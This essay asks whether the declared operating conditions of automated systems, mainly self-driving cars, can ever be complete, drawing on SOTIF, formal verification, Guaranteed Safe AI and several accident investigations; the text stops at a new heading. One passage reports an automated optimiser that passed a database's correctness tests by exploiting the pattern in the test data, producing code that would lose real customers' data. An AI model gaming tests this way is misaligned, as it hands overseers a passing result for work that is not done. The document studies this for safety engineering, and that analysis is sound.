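# Completeness of operating domains and the conditions nobody listed

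## Operating domains, their attributes and the conditions they leave out

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a manufacturer declares that an automated system should work. The term comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer might declare that a car drives itself only on motorways, by day and in dry weather. Engineers have since applied the idea to ships and farm machinery. A safety claim for such a system includes the ODD as a condition, for example that the car is safe enough as long as it stays within its domain.

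But the declaration is a list written by people, who overlook things. If nobody thought of smoke from a field fire drifting across the carriageway, smoke will not be on the list, and tests and proofs based on the list will probably not cover it either. Whether anyone can tell that such a list is complete is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one.

### The declared domain and the actual road

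The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an ODD in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". A note adds that "designed" here means "specified" (ISO, 2022). Work on a second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, so the 2022 text still stands. An ODD therefore records the conditions the maker specified, but does not establish that the car can cope with all of them. These conditions may concern place, time, weather or the vehicle itself, such as its speed or what its sensors can perceive.

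Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a conveniently short example. The system may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Each of these statements restricts one *attribute*, a named dimension along which the surroundings or the vehicle's operation can vary. Road type must equal "motorway", presence of pedestrians must be "false", speed must stay under the limit. In Shakeri's notation the attributes A₁ to Aₙ have sets of possible values D₁ to Dₙ, and everything the list is able to describe is the product

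D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

meaning every way of picking one value for each attribute. Shakeri calls this whole space the operational domain. The ODD is the part of it where all the statements come out true. At any moment the sensor readings pick out a single point, such as (motorway, no pedestrians, 55 km/h), and software can check whether that point lies in the permitted part.

An operating domain has two boundaries that are easy to confuse. The first separates permitted points in the space from forbidden ones. A car whose ODD excludes pedestrians crosses this boundary when someone walks onto the motorway, and a monitor has a fair chance of noticing. The second is the limit of what the space can describe, since real roads have features that no point in it captures. Shakeri mentions the type of asphalt, which some standards might include because it affects handling and others might omit as too fine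 a detail.

The related standard ISO 34503 uses the term *target operational domain* for the surroundings in which a vehicle is to operate. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) contrasts these with the surroundings the vehicle can handle. The separate term is useful for comparing the two, but if the maker describes both with the same attributes, the comparison won't reveal conditions those attributes leave out.

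Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an ODD that does not mention an attribute allows all of its values, so an ODD that does not mention smoke permits driving in smoke. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs that offers both a permissive and a restrictive mode. Even in restrictive mode, somebody must have named the attribute somewhere, because software cannot forbid values of an attribute that is missing from its vocabulary.

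### From a condition on the road to a collision

Car makers have a long-standing discipline for dealing with faults, such as a failed chip or a software bug, and its standard is ISO 26262. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which deals with cases where every part works as designed and the car still does something dangerous.

SOTIF has two central terms. A *functional insufficiency* is a shortcoming in the system's specification or technical capability. ISO's examples are an uncommon road sign missing from the specification and the limited range of a sensor. A *triggering condition* is the specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency and so contributes to hazardous behaviour.

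Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions*, trace one such chain. A car keeps its lane and its distance with the help of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. This has no consequences in their harmless scenario, but then the car enters a curve with a slower vehicle ahead in its lane. The radar detects that vehicle late, so the car brakes late and hits it from behind, even though no component has failed. The narrow field of view is the functional insufficiency, and the slower vehicle on the curve is the triggering condition. The late detection is a perception error, the late braking is the hazardous behaviour, and the danger of a rear-end collision is the hazard.

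Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that missing an obstacle in one camera frame is usually harmless because the car can make up for it by braking harder a moment later. A collision happens when the detector keeps missing the obstacle, perhaps because of bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. They also separate conditions that affect what the sensors receive from conditions that turn a mistake into harm. For example, an obstacle's colour can cause a camera system to miss it but doesn't change the consequences of failing to brake. Road friction doesn't affect the camera in their example, but it strongly affects whether the car stops in time. A list of conditions that matter for safety needs to include both kinds.

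### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios, which are sequences of scenes and the events that connect them, by two yes-or-no questions. The numbering below follows *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025).

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

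The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts a scenario as known if it is based on real-world observation, belongs to an existing database or was designed by experts, and as unknown otherwise. Scenarios can move between areas. In the procedure of *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a simulated run in which the navigation software violates a safety boundary exposes an Area 3 scenario. Safety engineers record it, which puts it in Area 2, and develop mitigations until it belongs in Area 1.

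The scheme does not show how large Area 3 is, so a team that has moved a hundred scenarios out of it cannot tell from the scheme whether it has nearly emptied the area or barely started.

An unknown scenario also differs from an unlisted condition. The same framework builds simulated layouts from triggering conditions that somebody named beforehand, including occlusion, clutter and narrow passages. A run can reveal a previously unknown arrangement of these conditions that makes the software fail, but it cannot reveal the effect of a condition the simulator cannot represent.

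### Three kinds of gap, and one problem that is not a gap

An ODD can lack an attribute altogether. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman is writing about training data, but any ODD that records pedestrians only as present or absent has the same gap, because it has no attribute for the colour of their clothing.

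A list can also include an attribute but omit one of its values. Suppose it describes the road surface as dry or wet. After rain stops, the road stays damp for a while, and a system trained only on the two extremes may treat it arbitrarily as either. This is the mildest kind of gap, since anyone who looks closely at "dry or wet" has a decent chance of thinking of "damp". A numerical scale would remove it by including every value between its endpoints, though the range could still be too narrow.

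The third kind is a missing combination of things that are all on the list. Koopman's example is a person, a pole and a stop sign, which are all commonplace, but the correct behaviour depends on how they are combined. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the pole is loose and the person is a road worker holding it up, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

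In Shakeri's formal model, a combination like this is already inside the domain, because the product contains every combination of listed values. The car is therefore allowed to drive there, even though nobody has considered what it should do. Considering every combination is infeasible, since twenty attributes with five values each give about 95 trillion combinations.

Which of the three kinds a condition belongs to depends on how someone draws up the list. If they add the attribute "sign mounting", with the values "fixed" and "hand-held", the road worker becomes a case of a missing attribute that has since been supplied. The division is still worth keeping because a computer can search combinations of listed values on its own but cannot produce a new dimension by recombining them.

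Conrad and Schildbach's own ODD, for driving on the German Autobahn, is more realistic but also leaves out conditions. It specifies a divided motorway of asphalt or concrete, curves with a bank angle of at most 8 degrees, no pedestrians or bicycles, vehicles that only drive forwards, temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, a limit on wind speed, friction coefficients from 0.15 to 1.2 and speed limits up to 130 km/h. When they checked it for problems, they noticed that drivers in a traffic jam form a lane for ambulances, which their planning software did not allow for, and that vehicles sometimes reverse on a motorway, for instance during a police operation. Friction can also drop suddenly on water, ice or oil. The list limits the friction coefficient but not how fast it changes, so a car can meet a dangerous change while every listed value stays within its limits.

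Leaving a condition off the list is different from listing it and having the system handle it badly. Koopman cites a press report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses, and that the attempt failed. Everyone involved knew about school buses. The radar on the bend is a similar case, since the Autobahn list explicitly names curves. Koopman's preferred definition of an edge case, anything that is under-represented in the training data, covers both omitted conditions and poor performance. That suits an engineer deciding what to train on next, but it is too broad for judging whether a list is complete, because it includes problems like these two, which a complete list would not solve.

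### Two planets and an unsuspected third

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, distinguish three ways a model can leave its user uncertain, and illustrate them with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer can model this universe with Newton's laws, which give every future position exactly, or with statistics, by recording the planets' positions and calculating probabilities.

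*Aleatory* uncertainty is the randomness within a probabilistic model. The statistical observer can state the chance of finding a planet in some region of space but cannot say whether it will be there at a given instant. This uncertainty cannot be reduced under that choice of model.

*Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that the observer is aware of. The observer estimates the probabilities from a finite number of sightings, so they are slightly off, and each new sighting improves them. The Newtonian observer faces another form of this uncertainty if the planets turn out to be lumpy bodies rather than the ideal points in the model. Newton's laws still hold, and better data on how the mass is distributed would correct the predictions.

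Then the planets move in a way that neither model predicted, because there is a third planet. Neither model had included it, so the observer had no quantity to be unsure about. This is *ontological* uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether the model contains the right things. The observer has to rebuild the models to include the third planet, because measuring the masses of the two known planets more precisely would not fix them.

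The same holds for a road. Whether it will rain during tomorrow's trip is aleatory uncertainty. How often it rains in that region is epistemic, and a few more years of weather records will help. If smoke matters but the list has no entry for it, the uncertainty is ontological, as it is for every missing attribute. Missing values and combinations are harder to classify, and Gansch and Adee concede that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is surprise. An inaccurate model gives answers that are somewhat off, while an incorrect one cannot account for some of the behaviour that occurs. They conclude that nobody can ever completely disregard ontological uncertainty for vehicles on open roads. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) similarly concludes that measures can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never remove it, so manufacturers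 must keep monitoring their vehicles in the field.

### What "complete" could mean

People who call a list of operating conditions complete, or complain that it is not, can mean at least three things.

People who call an operating domain complete can mean that it contains every condition in the world, but no list does. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, argue that public roads have infinitely many characteristics and interactions, and that new ones appear after a product goes on sale, so even a list that was exhaustive on release day would go out of date. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also assumes that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. Few engineers want such a list anyway, since most of its contents would be irrelevant to driving.

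A more sensible demand is that the list contain every condition *relevant to safety*, but relevance depends on the system as well as on the world. Metal structures beside the road may matter to a car with radar, as Poddey and colleagues note, while heat radiation may not matter until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. Conrad and Schildbach's Autobahn list has no entry for fog or darkness. The omission does no harm to their planning module, which is assumed to receive correct information about its surroundings from elsewhere in the car, but it would be serious for whoever designs the cameras. To be sure of listing every relevant condition, a maker would therefore need to know every functional insufficiency of the system, including the undiscovered ones. Poddey and colleagues accordingly use separate notation for the context that developers expect to be relevant, which is all they can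 work with, and the context that actually is relevant.

The third meaning is that the list contains *enough* conditions for the remaining risk to be acceptable. ISO 21448 uses this meaning. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard requires a manufacturer to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets criteria fixed in advance. Koopman similarly asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the rest. His answer is "perhaps", and for robotaxis he thinks it is easily a decade away, if it can be done at all. It is difficult because the rare events form what statisticians call a heavy tail. Each event is unlikely, but there are so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

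By this standard, a list can omit thousands of conditions and still pass if they are rare enough or do little damage, but it can fail because of a single omission that is common and deadly. Whether a list passes depends on how often the unlisted conditions occur and how much harm they do, and reading the list can't establish either.

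## Why a guarantee gives no warning when an attribute is missing

Two moments on the same motorway can match in every listed attribute and still differ in whether the car can drive safely. For example, smoke might hang over the road in only one of them, and smoke might not be on the list. Write *w* for a complete state of the world and *a(w)* for the values of its listed attributes. Any rule written in those attributes depends on *w* only through *a(w)*, so it gives the same answer for *w₁* and *w₂* if *a(w₁)* = *a(w₂)*. If *w₁* is safe and *w₂* is not, the rule either lets the car drive in both or keeps it out of both.

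Keeping the car out of both situations is sometimes sensible. Restricting the ODD to low speeds, for example, avoids some dangers nobody has thought of, though it also excludes a lot of harmless driving. But the listed attributes don't show where such caution is needed. Road tests are a partial exception, because the car then drives in *w* itself, including the smoke. If engineers log only the listed attributes, however, they will see one failure among thousands of successes with identical records.

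There is a precise sense in which a list can be enough. Let *F* be the event that the system fails during an hour of driving. The list is *sufficient* if, for every permitted combination of values *v* and every further variable *z*,

P(F | a(w) = v, z) = P(F | a(w) = v).

This means that someone who already knows the attributes learns nothing more about the chance of failure by learning *z*. *z* has to be a condition that exists before the hour begins, because if it could be "a collision is under way", no list would ever pass.

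Hardly any real list is sufficient in this sense, since there is always something else that makes a small difference. A weaker demand is that some bound β holds whatever *z* is:

P(F | a(w) = v, z) ≤ β for every z.

The overall failure rate for given attributes is an average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each value of *z* occurs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A system that meets this requirement therefore keeps its failure rate at or below β however the mix of hidden conditions changes. A failure rate measured in one place doesn't guarantee the same limit in another, where the mix may be different.

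### A clean test and a new city

Suppose a hidden condition *z* occurs in 1 hour out of 10,000 and makes the system fail half the time, and the system never fails otherwise. The probability that a 10,000-hour test misses *z* altogether is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 0.37. The probability that the test shows no failure is higher, about 0.61, because the system sometimes gets through *z* unharmed.

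After such a clean test, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 per hour. The true rate is 1 in 20,000, so the limit is correct. The company then expands to a city where *z* is 100 times as common.

| | Test city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| **Hours in which *z* occurs** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| **Failures per hour** | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| **Expected failures in 10,000 hours** | 0.5 | 50 |

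The failure rate has risen a hundredfold, to about 17 times the upper limit from the test, while every listed attribute has the same values as before, so a monitor that checks the ODD would raise no alarm. Statisticians can estimate the total probability of unseen conditions in the city where they tested, but the estimate doesn't transfer to a city with a different mix. To hold for every *z*, β would have to be at least 0.5, which nobody would accept as a safety claim.

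Adding *z* to the list would give the company a reason to find out how common *z* is in the new city before launching there, although it would not make the system better at handling *z*.

### What a proof assumes about its surroundings

A mathematical proof covers every case rather than a sample of them, so it might seem to avoid this trouble. But the cases come from a description of the environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the general form of such a result as

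E, M ⊨ P,

which means that the system M has the property P in an environment that behaves as E describes. If E leaves out smoke, the proof is still valid, but it does not apply to a smoky road.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had machine-checked proofs that the core software was correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. For example, Chapar relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but its connecting code used a protocol that can deliver duplicates, and a duplicate could make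 the stored data inconsistent.

The study is also good evidence for verification, because Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. Any network programmer could have named duplicate messages. This suggests that an omission from a world model can go unnoticed in a rigorous proof even when the missing condition is well known.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the difference between the environment model and the real environment the *model gap*. They argue that nobody can certify that the gap is closed by reasoning inside the model, because the claim concerns what the model omits. An engineer who adds smoke to the model still has to ask whether the enlarged model is adequate. They allow exceptions for bounded problems. An 8-bit adder has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a model can include all of them,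 and an engineer can certify that the circuit always gives the right sum. The certificate would not cover timing or behaviour at high temperatures.

A car whose makers forgot about smoke encounters it by chance, but an optimiser can end up searching for such omissions. In one of Krentsel and colleagues' cases, an automated optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The test data followed a predictable pattern. The optimiser produced a program that kept only the pattern's starting number and regenerated the values on request, which made the store about six times faster and passed every correctness test. Real customers store arbitrary values, and the program would have lost them. Nobody had written down that the values must be unpredictable, or even that the store must keep the values it is given.

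Omissions can enter at any stage of development. Poddey and colleagues describe development as a series of steps in which people turn one description into a more concrete one, such as an idea into requirements and requirements into code. Each step relies on assumptions, many of them unspoken. If an assumption is false, the new description no longer does the job of the old one, and they call the difference a *deductive gap*. Later refinement cannot close the gap, so the team has to go back to the step where the omission happened. If a team leaves smoke out of the requirements, for example, more detailed requirements derived from them will leave it out too.

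Tests may make matters worse, because engineers usually derive them from the same model as the design. The tests then pass and seem to support a false assumption. Poddey and colleagues call this a *misleading argument* and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence, because a gap in the evidence is at least visible. Krentsel and colleagues have a similar worry about adding more automated reviewers, which can examine the code more thoroughly but will miss whatever it leaves out if they work from the same documents. Poddey and colleagues recommend that engineers deliberately develop monitors outside the model to check assumptions. They concede that if no monitor covers an unsafe deviation, people discover it only through an unacceptable loss.

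### The qualification problem

This difficulty is older than automated driving. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, tried to express everyday knowledge in logic but could not finish listing the conditions under which an ordinary action succeeds. He called this the *qualification problem*. One of his examples is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and it must not leak, but people can always think of another requirement.

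McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, has a program assume that the only obstacles are those its facts imply. The program can then conclude that the boat will get across, and withdraw that conclusion if it learns of a leak. It can therefore act without an endless list of possible obstacles, as people evidently do. But the assumption is not evidence that the boat is sound. A permissive ODD relies on the same assumption for every attribute it does not mention.

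### Computing the weakest assumption

An algorithm can work out which conditions a system depends on from the system itself, without asking people to list them. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) shows how to do this for software components. The algorithm takes a component and a safety property and computes the *weakest assumption* under which the property holds. This assumption is the weakest because it rules out only the environments in which the component would violate the property.

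The designers of a motorised gate might describe its surroundings with four events: someone presses "open", someone presses "close", a car enters the gateway, and a car leaves it. The gate must never shut on a car. After someone presses "close", the motor shuts the gate at some moment that nobody outside can observe or control.

1. It combines the gate's possible behaviours with the property, and marks every state in which the gate has shut on a car as an error.
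2. It works backwards. If the gate can reach an error through its internal steps alone, the earlier state counts as an error too, because the surroundings can't prevent what follows. A car in the gateway while the gate is about to shut is therefore already an error.
3. It groups together states that nobody outside could tell apart, and counts a group as an error if any state in it is one.
4. It removes the errors. The sequences of events that remain, together with those the gate can never take part in, make up the weakest assumption.

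The result here is that no car may be in the gateway between "close" and the next "open". This result is complete for those four events, because the algorithm checked every sequence of them and left out no dangerous one.

But a child on a bicycle is not one of the four events, so the algorithm cannot return "and no child may be in the gateway" or a warning that there are too few events. The designers fixed the vocabulary before the algorithm started, and its result is complete only relative to that vocabulary. Northeastern University's *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* summarises a related approach, which measures how far the environment can deviate from the assumptions before the system becomes unsafe. This approach also covers only deviations the model can express.

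The designers of a gate can at least hope to list everything that crosses its interface. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) observes that the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, had similarly well-defined interfaces. The paper argues that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic.

In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) proposes managing without them by describing the environment only through the car's sensor readings. Engineers replace the true safety property, that the car never hits anything, with one about the objects its sensors detect over the next few moments. They then derive an assumption about the readings under which this substitute property holds, and the car checks the assumption as it drives. Seshia works through one case by hand, in which a car travels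 at 20 metres per second past a line of slower cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. With a braking distance of 40 metres, the car can avoid a collision as long as the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next one at less than 0.5. The other cars are too far ahead to matter.

A burst tyre, a wasp in the car and a wish to overtake all show up as sideways speed, so this one measurement replaces an open-ended list of reasons why a driver might pull out.

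The monitored readings don't cover two of the example's assumptions, however. Seshia notes that the braking distance ranges from about 24 to 48 metres, depending on the road surface, and uses 40. At 48 metres, a third car might be close enough to matter. Seshia also assumes, for simplicity, that the sensors detect every relevant object, and the substitute property guarantees the true one only if they do. If smoke hides a car from the laser sensor, the calculation omits that car's sideways speed. So the method replaces a list of things that can happen on the road with a list of ways in which sensors and brakes can depart from their models, which is probably shorter but which someone still has to compile.

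### The world model in guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework for advanced AI that depends just as much on a description of the environment. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, a *world model* describes what would follow from each of the AI's outputs, and a *verifier* checks the outputs against both.

Guaranteed Safe AI requires a world model that is sound, but not necessarily perfect. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, explains that the model should be an *overapproximation*, meaning it must allow everything that can really happen and may allow some things that cannot. For example, if the model puts a temperature below 50 degrees, it need not predict the exact value, but the real temperature must stay below 50. Where the designers don't know the right probabilities,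 the model can include a set of probability distributions instead of one. For errors that remain, the defence relies on a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious backup controller when they diverge. Designers can also verify the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down.

An overapproximation can cover conditions nobody has thought of, provided their effects stay within what the model allows. If the model lets tyre friction fall to 0.05 at any moment, it covers spilled grain that makes the road that slippery, even though grain is not in the model. The model does not cover a condition that heats the system to 60 degrees, or one that acts through a quantity the model lacks. In those cases the proof would still be valid, and nothing in it would show that the model was unsound.

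The obvious response is to make the model allow more behaviors, but Seshia and colleagues warn that overapproximate models of traffic are likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. If the model allows any car to swerve in any direction at any moment, staying parked might be the only plan that can be proved safe.

Critics doubt that the framework addresses the hard part of the problem. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that the framework's guarantees would apply only to simplified representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, where verification covered the onboard software but not the physical landing on Mars. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he thinks the framework only moves the problem, because its advocates now have to show that the world model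 matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means working directly through what could go wrong.

Defenders reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds, whose threat modelling also begins with whatever people think of. It is a weaker answer to Dickson, because auditors can examine a written assumption but have to notice a missing one for themselves.

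*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research topics and describes some of them as still challenging to construct. Later that year, the British research agency ARIA changed the direction of a programme it funds, which Dalrymple had led. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving so fast that paying for specialised ones no longer made sense. The programme widened its focus from controlling physical systems to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. A firewall has a much better-defined interface than a road, but Dalrymple's reasons for the change were speed and the threat of cyberattacks, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world.

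By May 2026 the programme's new director expected the remaining difficulty to lie in the assumptions. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, argues that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and checks during operation that compare observations with the model. It also wants a mathematical language that can express *Knightian* uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability. Such a language would let a model express this uncertainty about a quantity it contains, but someone would still have to include that quantity in the model.

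### Whether mathematics can deal with omissions

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that all quantitative work shares this limitation. (Fauriat discloses that the language model Claude generated the prose, and takes responsibility for the argument.) Every analysis uses a finite set of variables and categories, which Fauriat calls its *frame*. Anything outside the frame is missing from the calculation, so it does not widen the error bars. Analysts can vary the quantities in a model or average over several models, but they have to choose the quantities and models first. Fauriat concludes that uncertainty about the frame cannot be treated formally from inside it. A procedure for judging frames would need its own list of things to check, so it would have the same problem.

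The example of the two cities only partly supports this. In the new city, the hidden condition pushed the failure rate far beyond the error bars, as Fauriat would expect. But in the test city, the upper limit did allow for the unlisted *z*, because the testers counted failures whatever their cause. Error bars omit the effect of unlisted conditions when an analyst calculates the risk from a model of causes or when the mix of conditions changes, but not when the analyst counts failures in a representative sample. Fauriat in effect accepts this for *conformal prediction*, a statistical method whose error bars are valid as long as the conditions of use resemble the calibration conditions.

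Data can also show that a list is insufficient without showing what it lacks. Suppose the system drives 10,000 hours in each city, with the same listed attributes throughout, and fails 50 times in the new city and never in the old one. If the list were sufficient, each failure would be equally likely in either city, and the chance of all 50 falling in the new one would be less than one in a quadrillion. A statistician could therefore reject the list without having thought of smoke. But equal failure rates would not show that the list is sufficient, since *z* might be equally rare in both cities and common in a third.

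A third formal treatment is a bound that holds whatever the cause, like the β defined earlier. For example, the energy of a collision depends on the vehicle's mass and speed, so limiting both limits the energy regardless of why the vehicle failed to stop.

Fauriat is right that no calculation using only the listed attributes can establish that nothing is missing, unless the problem is as closed as the 8-bit adder. But the claim that omissions admit no formal treatment is too strong, even with the qualification "from inside the frame", because it confuses certifying a list with limiting the damage from its gaps. Each of these methods does have a frame of its own, as Fauriat could object, such as the assumption that a sample is representative or that a speed limiter works. But Fauriat also grants that some frames are better than others, and engineers can test a speed limiter on a track in an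 afternoon, while they have no comparable test for whether anything has been overlooked.

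## Failures traced to conditions the designers had not provided for

After an accident, investigators can compare the condition that caused it with those the designers had planned for. Sometimes the designers left out a condition that many other people knew about, or included it but the system still handled it badly. When a British Airways jet lost power on its approach to Heathrow in 2008, investigators concluded that the danger had been unknown when regulators certified the aircraft.

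### A velocity range inherited from Ariane 4

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and ran software from Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

Part of Ariane 5's software aligned the instruments before lift-off. It had no purpose after that, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4. It calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed.

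The unit then shut down, as its specification required for any such error. A backup unit running the same software had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer read the resulting error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side, and the rocket broke up.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial system's specification, so anyone who relied on the specification had no reason to check again.

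Horizontal velocity was therefore a known attribute, but the designers had not included some values that other people in the same programme knew. After the accident, engineers ran the inertial software in a simulation with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. A similar simulation before the launch would probably have revealed the problem.

### Ice in the fuel of British Airways flight 38

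On 17 January 2008 a Boeing 777 from Beijing lost thrust in both engines on approach to Heathrow and came down short of the runway. Everyone on board survived. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded that ice had probably blocked the fuel supply.

Jet fuel always contains a little water. During the long, cold cruise, the engines drew fuel slowly and ice built up inside the pipes. On the approach, the engines needed more fuel, and the faster flow released the ice. The ice collected at the fuel-oil heat exchanger, a device that warms the fuel with hot engine oil, and restricted the flow.

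According to the AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 1/2010*, the heat exchanger complied with the certification requirements. But a high concentration of soft ice could block it if the fuel was colder than −10 °C and flowing faster than an idling engine needs. The requirements did not cover this "as the risk was unrecognised at that time".

Regulators knew that fuel can contain ice, and their rules already required fuel systems to keep working with wet fuel at the worst temperature for icing. They had not considered that ice could build up over hours and then come loose all at once. The fuel on flight 38 met its specification and stayed well above its freezing point, so nothing the crew could measure was out of range. Conrad and Schildbach's Autobahn list has a similar gap, since it sets limits on friction but not on how fast it can change.

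The ice had melted before investigators could look for it, so they had to reconstruct what happened with laboratory rigs. In November 2008 another 777 with the same type of engine lost power in one engine over the United States, which supported their explanation. The AAIB recommended that regulators review the certification requirements to ensure that fuel systems can tolerate a build-up and sudden release of ice.

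Redundancy did not prevent either accident. Ariane 5 had two inertial units, and the 777 had two engines with separate fuel feeds. Such duplication protects well against a random fault in one unit, but a condition the designers overlooked can disable both at once.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

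The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

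The design covered pedestrians and crosswalks but not pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a hazard that was widely known. Signs at the spot told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, which suggests that the local authorities knew people crossed there, and most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen away from intersections. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which recognised Herzberg and would have started braking more than four seconds before the collision.

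The omission was one of several causes. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators.

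### School buses after a software update

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued several recalls in 2025 and 2026. These recalls are formal notices of safety defects, which are often fixed by a software update that the company installs remotely. Waymo writes the recall reports itself and files them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

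In December 2025 Waymo recalled its driving software because cars had passed stopped school buses. Other traffic has to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had considered school buses, since its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began with a software release in August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, so the car drove on to make room.

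The buses and the roads had not changed, but the software update had created a new functional insufficiency. A review of the operating domain in July could not have found it, however complete its list of conditions. Any list of safety-relevant conditions has this practical difficulty, because a software change can immediately make a new condition relevant.

Waymo told NHTSA it knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected systems. It believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

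But the violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 24 of them by mid-January 2026, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The extra training with a school district's help, which Koopman mentions, also failed to stop them. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to review in November 2026 whether the update had been adequate, and that the agency said most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

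The update did not end the problem. Most of the incidents happened after it, but this does not show that it made things worse, because the period after the update was almost a year and the period before it was about two months. NHTSA still has to determine whether the later incidents have the same cause as the earlier ones.

### A flood the car had detected

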